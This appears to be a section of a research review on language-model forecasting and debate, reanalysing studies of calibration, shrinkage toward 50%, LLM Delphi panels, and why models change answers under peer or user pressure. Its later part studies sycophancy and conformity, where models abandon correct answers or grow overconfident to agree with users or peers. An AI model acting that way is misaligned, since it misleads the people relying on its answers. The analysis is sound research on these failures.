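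Gemini condensed comments from Metaculus into three pieces of background for each question. The models in a group either all read all three pieces (shared information) or each read a different one (distributed information). Each model gave a forecast and a rationale, read those of the other two, and forecast again. The second prompt told the models to review their own reasoning critically and not to feel obliged to change. The group's forecast was the median of the three probabilities.

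| Group | Information | Log loss, first round | Log loss, second round | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Distributed | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Copies | Distributed | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Only the mixed groups with shared information improved significantly, by about 4% (p = 0.017). Brier scores showed the same pattern, falling from 0.162 to 0.153 in that condition (p = 0.014). But Schneider and Schramm ran four tests without correcting for multiple comparisons. The usual Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by four, and 0.017 is above the resulting 0.0125. If deliberation had no effect in any condition, four independent tests would still produce at least one result this strong about 7% of the time.

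Groups made up of copies of one model did not measurably improve. With shared information, the 95% interval for their change in log loss runs from about −0.007 to +0.047, which rules out an improvement as large as that of the mixed groups. With distributed information, the interval is too wide to rule one out. Most of the average increase in log loss with shared information came from Gemini, whose log loss rose by 0.052, while GPT-5's rose by 0.009 and Claude's fell by 0.002. Each model answered only about 67 questions in these groups, and none of the models' changes was significant.

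The study has no re-asking control, so some of the mixed groups' gain could come from considering the question a second time. The groups of copies partly make up for this because they received the same second prompt. Each model also supplied a third of the forecasts in both kinds of group, so re-asking alone should have affected both similarly. With shared information, the changes in the two kinds of group differ by 0.040, or about 2.5 standard errors if the two results are independent. This difference is better evidence that the choice of peers matters than the p-value of 0.017 alone. With distributed information, the difference is 0.030, only about 1.1 standard errors.

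It is less clear what the models learned from peers of a different kind. If they pooled their information, as Schneider and Schramm had expected, groups with distributed information should have gained more. But the background did not significantly improve even the first forecasts, so the models may have had little useful information to pool. A different model might instead notice a consideration that three copies of the same model would all miss, since copies tend to make the same mistakes.

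### A better score with no visible change in calibration

Schneider and Schramm also drew calibration curves, which plot how often events happened against the probability the groups gave them. A diagonal line represents perfect calibration. The curves for the two rounds mostly overlapped, and neither was consistently closer to the diagonal.

Log loss can fall without any change in calibration because it also rewards discrimination. Suppose a group gives each of 100 events a 50% probability, and half of them happen. After deliberation, it gives 60% to 50 of the events, of which 30 happen, and 40% to the other 50, of which 20 happen. Its log loss falls from 0.693 to 0.673, and this fall of 0.020 matches the gain of the mixed groups with shared information. Both sets of forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but only the second distinguishes more likely events from less likely ones.

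The curves are too noisy to show that the real gain came about this way. If events that a group forecasts at 87% happen 80% of the time, lowering those forecasts to 80% improves log loss by 0.019. That 7-point correction could easily go unnoticed in a curve, because with 202 questions in ten bins, each bin holds about twenty forecasts, and the share of events that happen in a bin near 80% has a standard error of about 9 points. The study therefore doesn't show whether deliberation improved calibration, discrimination or both.

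### Moving every forecast towards 50%

An overconfident forecaster can improve its scores by moving all its forecasts towards 50%, without learning anything about the events. *Why Multi-Agent Conversations Cannot Fix LLM Forecasting* (2025), an anonymous manuscript submitted to a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, compares this adjustment with conversation between models. It tests six open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on 483 yes-or-no questions from Manifold Markets, a play-money prediction market.

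In the conversations, twenty copies of a model talked in pairs over four rounds, in turns of at most 75 tokens. They exchanged arguments rather than forecasts, although some volunteered a probability. The forecast was the output probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The mechanical adjustment replaces a forecast *p* with

$$p' = (1-\lambda)\,p + 0.5\,\lambda$$

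At λ = 0 the forecast doesn't change, and at λ = 1 it becomes 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best λ without conversation was 0.74, which turns a forecast of 95% into 0.26 × 0.95 + 0.37, or about 62%. If events that the model forecasts at 95% happen 65% of the time, this adjustment improves the Brier score for those forecasts from 0.32 to 0.23. It doesn't change the order of the forecasts, so AUROC stays the same.

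The table gives Brier scores with and without conversation, before and after this adjustment.

| | Alone | Conversation | Alone, adjusted | Conversation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.327 | 0.319 | 0.221 | 0.226 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.342 | 0.275 | 0.230 | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.240 | 0.251 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 0.445 | 0.319 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.354 | 0.315 | 0.239 | 0.246 |
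| Qwen1.5-32B | 0.375 | 0.342 | 0.235 | 0.223 |

(The manuscript's main table gives 0.282 for Llama-3.1-8B alone, but the 19.7% improvement it reports and its other tables fit 0.342.)

Conversation significantly improved three of the six models, those with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, but all six still did worse than always forecasting 50%. The mechanical adjustment helped every model more than conversation did, and after the adjustment, conversation made no significant difference. The gain from conversation therefore seems to have come from lower confidence, since better information about the events should still have improved the adjusted forecasts.

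The scores don't establish the manuscript's stronger claim that conversation and the adjustment are "functionally equivalent". For Qwen1.5-7B, the best λ was 0.97 alone and 0.94 after conversation, so the adjustment turned nearly every forecast into about 50%. Any two sets of useless forecasts would get the same score of 0.25 after that adjustment. For the other models, the adjusted scores come from a held-out fifth of the questions. That is fewer than a hundred questions, too few to detect a small gain in discrimination.

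Peers may not have been necessary for most of the improvement, either. In another condition, the models wrote four arguments without reading anyone else's and then gave a forecast. This lowered the Brier score of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.288 and that of Qwen1.5-7B to 0.336, in both cases more than four-fifths of the gain from conversation. For Llama-3.1-70B, writing arguments alone raised the score to 0.449, whereas conversation left it almost unchanged. The manuscript takes a slight rise in large models' best λ after conversation as evidence that conversation makes them more overconfident, but the Brier scores of the two largest models did not get worse.

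Moving forecasts towards 50% only helps if they are too extreme, and some systems' forecasts are already too close to 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several agents search for information and forecast independently, and a supervising model looks for disagreements in their reasoning and checks the facts behind them. It reports that when an event's true probability is about 85%, the forecast is often nearer 60%. The system then applies a statistical correction to the final forecast. Moving 60% to 85% with the formula above would require a λ of −2.5, but the search in the anonymous manuscript covered only values from 0 to 1.

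A fair test of deliberation would therefore fit λ, positive or negative, to the first forecasts and check whether the second forecasts are still better than the adjusted first ones. Schneider and Schramm did not run this comparison. Their models' first forecasts were already fairly well calibrated, so a simple adjustment would probably have had less to correct than in the small models.

### Probabilities without reasons

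Schneider and Schramm's groups saw probabilities and reasons together. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) removed the reasons in one condition. They gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, 375 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents collected before the outcome. All copies read the more relevant half of the documents, and the system divided the rest among them so that each copy had some evidence of its own. The final forecast averaged the copies' log odds, with more weight on forecasts further from 50%.

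| | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| Two rounds, without reasons | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| Two rounds, with reasons | 0.178 | 77.9% |
| Two rounds, with reasons, all documents shared | 0.193 | 75.7% |
| Three rounds, with reasons | 0.196 | 75.7% |

Seeing only the other copies' forecasts did not improve the Brier score, but seeing their reasons as well improved it by 0.028. The forecasts-only condition is also a rough control for asking again, because those copies had a second chance to answer too. The second chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

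Li and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to divided evidence, but their results support this less well. Across three runs of the main experiment, the average Brier score fell from 0.208 before the exchange to 0.189 after it, with a standard deviation of 0.009 between runs. The score with all documents shared was 0.193, less than half a standard deviation from 0.189. They also give no first-round score for copies that share all documents, so the gain from deliberation with identical evidence is unknown. The exchange helped DeepSeek-V3.2 by about as much (0.184 to 0.163) and Llama 4 Scout by much less (0.209 to 0.204).

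They also argue on theoretical grounds that bare probabilities should fail, because exchanging numbers can only lose information about the outcome. This is true of a copy that keeps revising its own forecast, but a peer's forecast can carry information from documents the copy hasn't read. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows both cases with invented tasks that have exact answers. In one task, three models each saw a private sensor reading that was right 70% of the time and an inspection result that all three shared. A formula combined their stated probabilities, counting the shared result only once, and recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 cases.

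In another task, one model was given a customer's order, another was given the product's specifications, and the question was whether the product matched the order. The same formula got 44 of 60 cases right, whereas a model that read the underlying facts got all 60. The two Qwen models reported their own probabilities exactly, so in their case the errors came from sending probabilities instead of facts. The earlier example of the two coins has the same structure. Because a formula combined the probabilities, these tests show what information the probabilities contain but don't measure how well a language model would use them.

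Li and colleagues describe the Brier score as a measure of calibration, although it also reflects discrimination, and they report no ECE. Their results do allow a rough estimate of overconfidence. The copies' forecasts were on average 36 points from 50%, so their average confidence in the outcome they considered more likely was 86%. The group was right 78% of the time. If the individual copies were about as accurate as the group, they were overconfident by about 8 points.

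### Delphi panels of language models

Some researchers have run the Delphi method with language models as the experts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini play roles such as economist or policy analyst and forecast 100 resolved Metaculus questions. After each round, every copy received the individual responses and a statistical summary. The rounds stopped once the standard deviation of the forecasts fell below 10 points, or after five rounds.

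The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus crowd on these questions, and its forecasts were less extreme. Barrett and colleagues point out that the comparison favours the crowd, which could use more than six months of later news. But later news mainly improves discrimination, so the panel's forecasts could be better calibrated than the crowd's but less useful.

This comparison doesn't show the effect of the feedback either, because Barrett and colleagues don't compare the panel's final calibration with its first-round calibration. The final average also gave more weight to copies whose forecasts varied less between rounds, so a copy that ignored its peers would count for more than one that changed its forecast in response to them.

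Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, report expected calibration error (ECE) only for a single round without feedback. Panels of five personas estimated how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity benchmarks. The ECE was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The ranges that panelists considered plausible contained the true figure in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

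Lorenz and Fritz also compared estimates in a separate exercise with feedback, on the risk of ransomware attacks. Estimates from different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points at first and 0.5 points after feedback. Estimates from the same persona on two different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points after feedback. A user who took the final agreement within one panel as a sign of certainty would overlook a much larger disagreement between models. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of first-round estimates and the disagreement between models instead.

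### Sharing against independent pooling

A developer with several forecasts can also combine them without showing any model what the others said. Schoenegger and colleagues found that the median of twelve models' independent forecasts was about as accurate as a crowd of 925 people. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied 70 forecasters, each a combination of model, prompt and information, on questions from the benchmark ForecastBench. They formed 16 comparison groups and tested whether any two weaker forecasters, when combined, could match the one with the best Brier score in their group. The combined forecast was a weighted sum, with weights learned from separate questions.

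In 11 of the 16 groups, at least one pair of weaker forecasters matched or beat the best individual, and in all 16 at least one such pair came within 5% of the best individual's Brier score. The successful pairs were generally well calibrated. Each group had about 70 pairs, so these results don't show that a typical pair would do as well. Correcting each forecaster's calibration separately could not generally account for the gains, so the pairs seem to have benefited from combining different information. In the conversations between copies, by contrast, the gain disappeared after such a correction. Adding more forecasters did not consistently help.

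Sharing is worthwhile only if it improves on this kind of pooling. Schneider and Schramm took the median of the three forecasts in both rounds, so the gain of 0.020 in their mixed groups is a gain over a simple form of pooling, though not over weights learned from past questions.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested whether the way agents are coordinated affects calibration or discrimination. They compared five arrangements of agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.6 with the same tools and prompt template and without web search. They split the Brier score into its components and predicted beforehand how each arrangement would affect them. Three of the five predictions were right about the direction of the effect, but no difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for multiple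 tests. They had only 100 questions. Schneider and Schramm had twice as many, and even in their least variable condition they could reliably detect only changes in log loss of about 0.023 or more, which is slightly larger than the gain they found.

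## Explanations of the harm: sycophancy, conformity and their rivals

When peers make a model's answers or confidence worse, researchers often blame sycophancy, as Bertalanič and Fortuna did. The word implies that training on human approval has taught the model to agree. But other processes could also make a model abandon a right answer or become too sure of a wrong one, and they call for different remedies. If models give in to majorities, a developer can look for peers that disagree with each other. If models treat votes as evidence but misjudge how reliable the peers are, telling them the peers' reliability should help. If long prompts disrupt their work, the developer can shorten the peers' messages, whatever they contain.

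### What each explanation predicts

The table lists six explanations. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency of estimates to shift toward a number seen earlier, even an irrelevant one.

| Explanation | What should move the model | Expected effect on calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Who holds the opinion: a user should have more influence than an equally reliable third party | Overconfidence in whatever the user favours |
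| Conformity | How many peers agree, even if their votes carry no information | Overconfidence in the majority's answer |
| Reasonable deference | The peers' reliability, the plausibility of their answer and the model's own doubt | Good calibration, if the model judges the peers' reliability correctly |
| Anchoring | Any number on display, even an arbitrary one | Confidence moves towards the displayed number, whether or not that number is accurate |
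| Disturbance | A second request or a longer prompt, whatever the text says | Accuracy changes and confidence does not follow |
| Self-attachment | The sight of an answer labelled as the model's own | Overconfidence in answers that the model keeps |

More than one of these explanations can apply in the same exchange, and their predictions overlap. If six peers all choose Saturn, sycophancy towards peers, conformity and reasonable deference all predict a move towards Saturn, so recording that move isn't enough to tell them apart. An experiment has to vary something about which they make different predictions, such as who the peers are, how reliable they are or whether there are any peers at all.

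### Why a changed answer does not prove sycophancy

Bayes' rule gives a standard for separating sycophancy from a sensible response to evidence. Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer to a question is Jupiter, the only other possible answer is Saturn, and someone who is right 60% of the time says "Saturn". The model's confidence in Jupiter should fall to 61%. If it instead falls to 55% when the speaker is a third party and to 35% when the speaker is the user, the model has overreacted by 6 points to the third party and by 26 to the user. The first 6 points reflect a general tendency to give opinions too much weight. Only the other 20 are evidence of sycophancy, because they depend on the speaker being the user.

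Atwell and colleagues make this comparison in *BASIL*. It is fair only if the model has no reason to think the user is better informed than the third party. Shifting further for the user also isn't always harmful. If the model ignored the third party and stayed at 70%, but moved to 61% for the user, its sycophancy would have brought it to the right figure.

Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for this measurement. A model that is 55% sure of Jupiter should drop to 45% in response to the same speaker, so switching to Saturn is correct and not a sign of sycophancy. A model that is 95% sure should drop only to 93%. If it drops to 55% instead, it has overreacted by 38 points, but the count misses this error because the model's answer is still Jupiter.

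### Right answers that no peer shares

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, looked for the cause of harmful revisions in ordinary debates. They formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which debated questions on common sense, academic subjects (MMLU) and school mathematics for two rounds. In 21 of the 30 combinations of group and task, a vote after the debate was less accurate than a vote on the first answers. Many of the differences are small compared with their standard errors, but not the largest, where accuracy on MMLU fell from 40.0% to 28.0% for a group of one Llama and two Mistral copies.

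Models were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it, and less likely the more peers agreed. Wynn and colleagues take this as strong preliminary evidence of social influence, but we would also expect it from a model that weighed the votes correctly. Suppose that three models each have a 70% chance of being right on a question with two possible answers, and that they err independently. A model whose answer neither peer shares is right only 30% of the time, so it should switch, even though three in ten of these switches will give up a right answer. If one peer agrees with it, it is right 70% of the time and should stay, so all of its harmful revisions would occur when neither peer agreed.

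Simply asking the model again could produce the same pattern. When a model is right and both peers are wrong, the question is often hard, and the right answer may be a lucky guess that the model might not repeat. Wynn and colleagues had no re-asking control to rule this out, and their debate prompt asked for "an updated answer", which may have encouraged changes.

Wynn and colleagues tested a remedy for sycophancy, a prompt telling each model that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that its goal was to maximise the total. This did not significantly reduce harmful revisions, and in many cases there were more of them. They conclude that no single mechanism, such as sycophancy, can fully explain the failures. That may be true, but the result is weak evidence against any of the explanations. A line in a prompt may be too weak to override a habit from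 training. And a model that switches because it considers two votes better evidence than its own answer would also switch when rewarded for being right.

The mixed groups suggest that some of the harm may come from deference that would be reasonable among equally accurate models. When one copy of GPT-4o-mini debated two copies of Mistral, the group's accuracy fell from 65.8% to 58.8%. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini alone was right 82.6% of the time and Mistral 34.0%. If both spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, the odds favor GPT-4o-mini's answer over any particular alternative by about 14 to 1, and two independent Mistral votes for that alternative multiply its odds by only 2.4. GPT-4o-mini should therefore normally keep its answer, but the prompt called the peers only "other agents" and didn't indicate how weak they were.

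### Telling a model about its peers

Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026), in *Too Polite to Disagree*, gave models some of this missing information. A user asserted a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, and six Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 32 billion parameters judged whether the user was correct. In later rounds, the models saw each other's verdicts and could change their own. In some discussions, they also saw a label for each peer, from "least sycophantic" to "very sycophantic", based on how readily that peer had endorsed wrong users on separate questions. The most effective version of the labels raised the final majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. In a repeat on 15 other subjects, the gain was about 14 points.

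A model that weighs evidence well should benefit from such labels. Suppose two peers each endorse 90% of users who are right, but the more sycophantic peer also endorses 30% of users who are wrong, while the other endorses only 2% of them. An endorsement from the more sycophantic peer should triple the odds that the user is right, and one from the other peer should multiply them by 45.

The experiment can't show that the models used the labels this way, because the user was always wrong. Anything that made the models less likely to agree with the user would have raised their accuracy. The prompt alone may have done that, since it explained the labels by referring to "the user's incorrect stance". When Kasprova and colleagues assigned the labels at random, agreement with the user still fell, though generally by less than with the real labels. Some of the 10.5 points therefore probably comes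 from the warning in the prompt rather than the information in the labels. Adding users who were right would show whether the labels helped the models distinguish right users from wrong ones or only made them disagree more often.

Kasprova and colleagues say they study sycophancy towards the user, as distinct from conformity to peers. Their results suggest that one model's deference to a user can spread to other models through its votes, but don't show that models are sycophantic towards each other. The results also concern accuracy, not calibration.

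A model can also infer what its peers are like from their earlier answers. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduces KAIROS, a benchmark that simulates a quiz. Before each new question, the model reads a record of earlier questions with its own answers and its peers' answers. The peers agreed with it on between 0% and 100% of these questions. Song and colleagues call this percentage the level of trust, although it measures the peers' agreement with the model rather than their accuracy.

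On the new question, each peer either repeats the answer the model gave alone or opposes it. If that answer was right, an opposing peer chooses either the most or the least plausible wrong option, as ranked by the model. The table gives the percentage of right answers that Qwen2.5-14B kept.

| | Peers had never agreed with it | Peers had always agreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Peers repeat the right answer | 95.4 | 99.2 |
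| Peers choose the most plausible wrong answer | 67.5 | 54.0 |
| Peers choose the least plausible wrong answer | 73.6 | 51.2 |

Re-asking can't account for the difference between the columns, because the model answers a second time in both. Part of the difference is reasonable. If a model is usually right, reliable peers will agree with it more often than unreliable ones, so past agreement is weak evidence of reliability. The behaviour in the last two rows is harder to justify. A vote for an implausible option should be less persuasive, and it was when the peers had no record of agreement. But when they had always agreed with Qwen, it gave up its right answer about as often for the least plausible option as for the most plausible one. This looks more like following familiar peers whatever they choose than weighing evidence, so it supports conformity over reasonable deference as the explanation.

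Song and colleagues also estimated confidence from how much a model's predictions varied over repeated runs, and found that confidence stayed roughly constant as trust in the peers rose. When trusted peers opposed Qwen's correct answers, it kept fewer of them but was no less confident, so it probably became more overconfident on those questions. Song and colleagues reported no calibration score to confirm this.

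Their broader finding, that models lose more right answers than they gain, depends on how they scripted the peers. Each peer is equally likely to repeat the model's answer, oppose it with a plausible option or oppose it in the "easy" way. When the model is right, only the peer that repeats its answer is right. When the model is wrong, the "easy" opponent gives the right answer and the other two usually don't. A peer is therefore right only about a third of the time, so any model that is right more often than that on its own would lose accuracy on average by following it.

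Song and colleagues also tried prompts that urged the model to judge its peers critically or to reflect on its answer. On average, these prompts widened the relative gap between the model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with peers, so they worked no better against social influence than the payoff prompt. Reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised accuracy with peers. It also lowered the models' average confidence in the right answers they kept, from 0.88 to 0.72. Whether that improved calibration depends on how much their confidence in wrong answers fell.

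### Do the peers' names matter?

If models were sycophantic towards other models, they might defer more to peers they recognise. *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this in a system that rates political statements on their argument, respect for opponents and emotional appeal. Three models, acting as a critical, a balanced and a charitable reader, rate each statement from −2 to +2 on each scale. If their ratings differ enough, each model reads the other two models' ratings and reasons and may revise its own ratings. Dietrich either showed or hid the models' names and measured how many points each model moved, on average, towards its peers' mean rating.

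| | Names visible | Names hidden throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Three copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| One of each | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The models moved towards their peers whether or not they could see names. With five runs per statement, none of the differences between the columns was statistically significant. Dietrich nevertheless recommends mixed groups, partly because the mixed group moved slightly less when names were visible, while groups of copies moved slightly more, but these differences are too uncertain to support the recommendation.

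Dietrich calls any movement towards the peers sycophancy, but some of it would occur even if the models never saw each other's ratings. Suppose three copies would each normally rate a statement 0, but one gives −1 by chance. If all three then rate it again and give 0, the odd one has moved a full point towards its peers. The average movement across the three is 0.33, which is within the reported range. The system makes such cases common by starting a second round only when the ratings differ. The assigned roles should also produce some lasting differences, so chance may explain less of the movement than in this example. Only a control in which the models rate again without seeing their peers' ratings could show how much it explains.

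The remaining change could have several causes, because the models saw numbers that could anchor them, ratings from two peers, and reasons that may have persuaded them. In one published case, GPT-5.2 lowered a rating from 0 to −1 and explained that the statement presented a disputed effect of the minimum wage as certain. That could be a good reason to change. The ratings have no right answers to compare with, so they can't show whether the changes were improvements or how they affected calibration.

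### Attachment to the model's own answer

A model's attachment to its own answers works against deference to peers. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much less often when that answer was visible in the conversation. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured how a model's confidence in an answer depends on whether the answer appears in the model's turn or the user's. They took MMLU questions and presented each of the four options as the answer, once in each turn. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether the answer was correct, a stated percentage, and a phrase ranging from "very low" to "very high".

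The table shows how much higher confidence and ECE were when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first two columns are averages over six open-weight models.

| | Open-weight models: confidence | Open-weight models: ECE | GPT-5.2: confidence | GPT-5.2: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | +16 points | +0.098 | +8 points | +0.077 |
| Stated percentage | +18 points | +0.179 | +11 points | +0.087 |
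| Phrase | +27 points | +0.261 | +22 points | +0.113 |

The experimenters had inserted every option, so the models were more confident in answers that only appeared to be theirs. At least one question also changed from asking about "the answer" to "your answer", which may have contributed to the higher confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that sycophancy should have had the opposite effect, making the models more confident in the user's answer. This is a weak test of sycophancy, because the prompts only ask how likely a given answer to a question is to be right, and the user never claims to believe it. A model could favor its own answers and still switch when a user insists on a different one.

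Their remedy is to move the model's answer into the user's turn before asking for confidence. The gain on MMLU exaggerates the benefit, because almost any method of lowering confidence would have helped there. Only one option in four is right, so confidence should average 25%, but depending on the measure it averaged 50% to 79% for answers in the model's own turn and 34% to 61% for answers in the user's turn. The remedy also reduced ECE by an average of 0.06 to 0.18 on school mathematics and an open-ended version of MMLU, where no options are listed. The study reports no AUROC, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones any better.

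Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not test the remedy on models that had just read their peers' responses. It might help there when a model had kept its answer and was too sure of it, but it would worsen any underconfidence that peers had already caused. It also would not remove the whole problem. Across the same six models, instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) raised ECE on MMLU by 0.13 on average, and the chat format added only 0.03. Much of the overconfidence in a second round may therefore be unrelated to peers or to the model's attachment to its answer.

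*Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* found that models did not generally become more confident as they elaborated on their answers, as they might if they trusted their own words. After four neutral requests, such as one for more detail, confidence had fallen by 3.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and risen by 0.7 for GPT-5.2 and 0.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Confidence on factual questions did not change, probably because it was already close to 100%. Claude's fall came almost entirely from open-ended questions, on which its confidence dropped by 9.4 points. Each model answered only 15 questions in this condition, five of each type, and Claude's result (p = 0.029) would not be statistically significant after correcting for the three models tested.

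The study also claims that follow-up requests prevent calibration from improving, but its ECE figures look unreliable. Gemini's ECE fell from 0.327 to 0.005 when it received the same questions again in a new conversation. It had no memory of the earlier conversation, so it can't have learned to be better calibrated. The scoring is a more likely cause. A third of the questions were open-ended and had no single right answer. If a model is almost certain of everything, counting all of its open-ended answers as wrong gives an ECE of about 0.33, and counting them all as right brings it close to zero.

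### Where the word "sycophancy" goes too far

Disturbance has the most direct support of the six explanations, because experimenters can measure it by removing the peers. Re-asking alone accounted for much of the change in several debates, and irrelevant text weakened discrimination about as much as peers' reasoning did. But disturbance can't explain why models abandon many more right answers when a panel unanimously opposes them, or why copies of a model agree more after a debate than after reading irrelevant text.

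The main explanations for the effect of unanimous panels are conformity and reasonable deference, but neither fits perfectly. Models do respond to an adviser's stated accuracy and to the plausibility of its answer, as a reasonable reader would. But Gemma 3 12B often switched for an adviser with 50% accuracy, whose vote provides no evidence, and Qwen2.5-14B followed trusted peers to options it had considered implausible. The explanation that fits best is that models treat votes as evidence but misjudge how strong that evidence is. This would make them overconfident in a shared answer when their peers are weaker or more alike than they assume. It also explains why information about the peers might help more than an instruction to resist them.

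The case for anchoring is weak. In Dhayalkar's experiment, models often moved past a peer's estimate or away from it, which a simple pull towards the number would not produce. A direct test would be to show a model a confidence score and tell it that the score was random.

Sycophancy is a better explanation when a user expresses an opinion than when models exchange answers. One result from Kumaran and colleagues is evidence against it as a general explanation of peer influence. A sycophantic model should overweight both agreeing and opposing advice, but theirs overweighted opposing advice far more. Dietrich's study uses the term for any move towards a peer, which is too broad because the same move could be a response to evidence or a chance difference disappearing.

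Sycophancy learned from users could still affect how models respond to peers, because experimenters often put peers' messages in the user's turn, and training may have made models agreeable towards anything that appears there. To test this, an experimenter could present the same opinion as the user's, as a peer's message in the user's turn, and as a peer's message outside it, such as in a tool's output. The prompt would state the same accuracy for the speaker each time, and a control that only repeats the question would account for the effect of asking twice. If confidence changed more in response to the user's opinion than to the tool's output, that would be evidence of sycophancy. If a peer's message also had more influence inside the user's turn than outside it, then sycophancy learned from users would be affecting exchanges between models.
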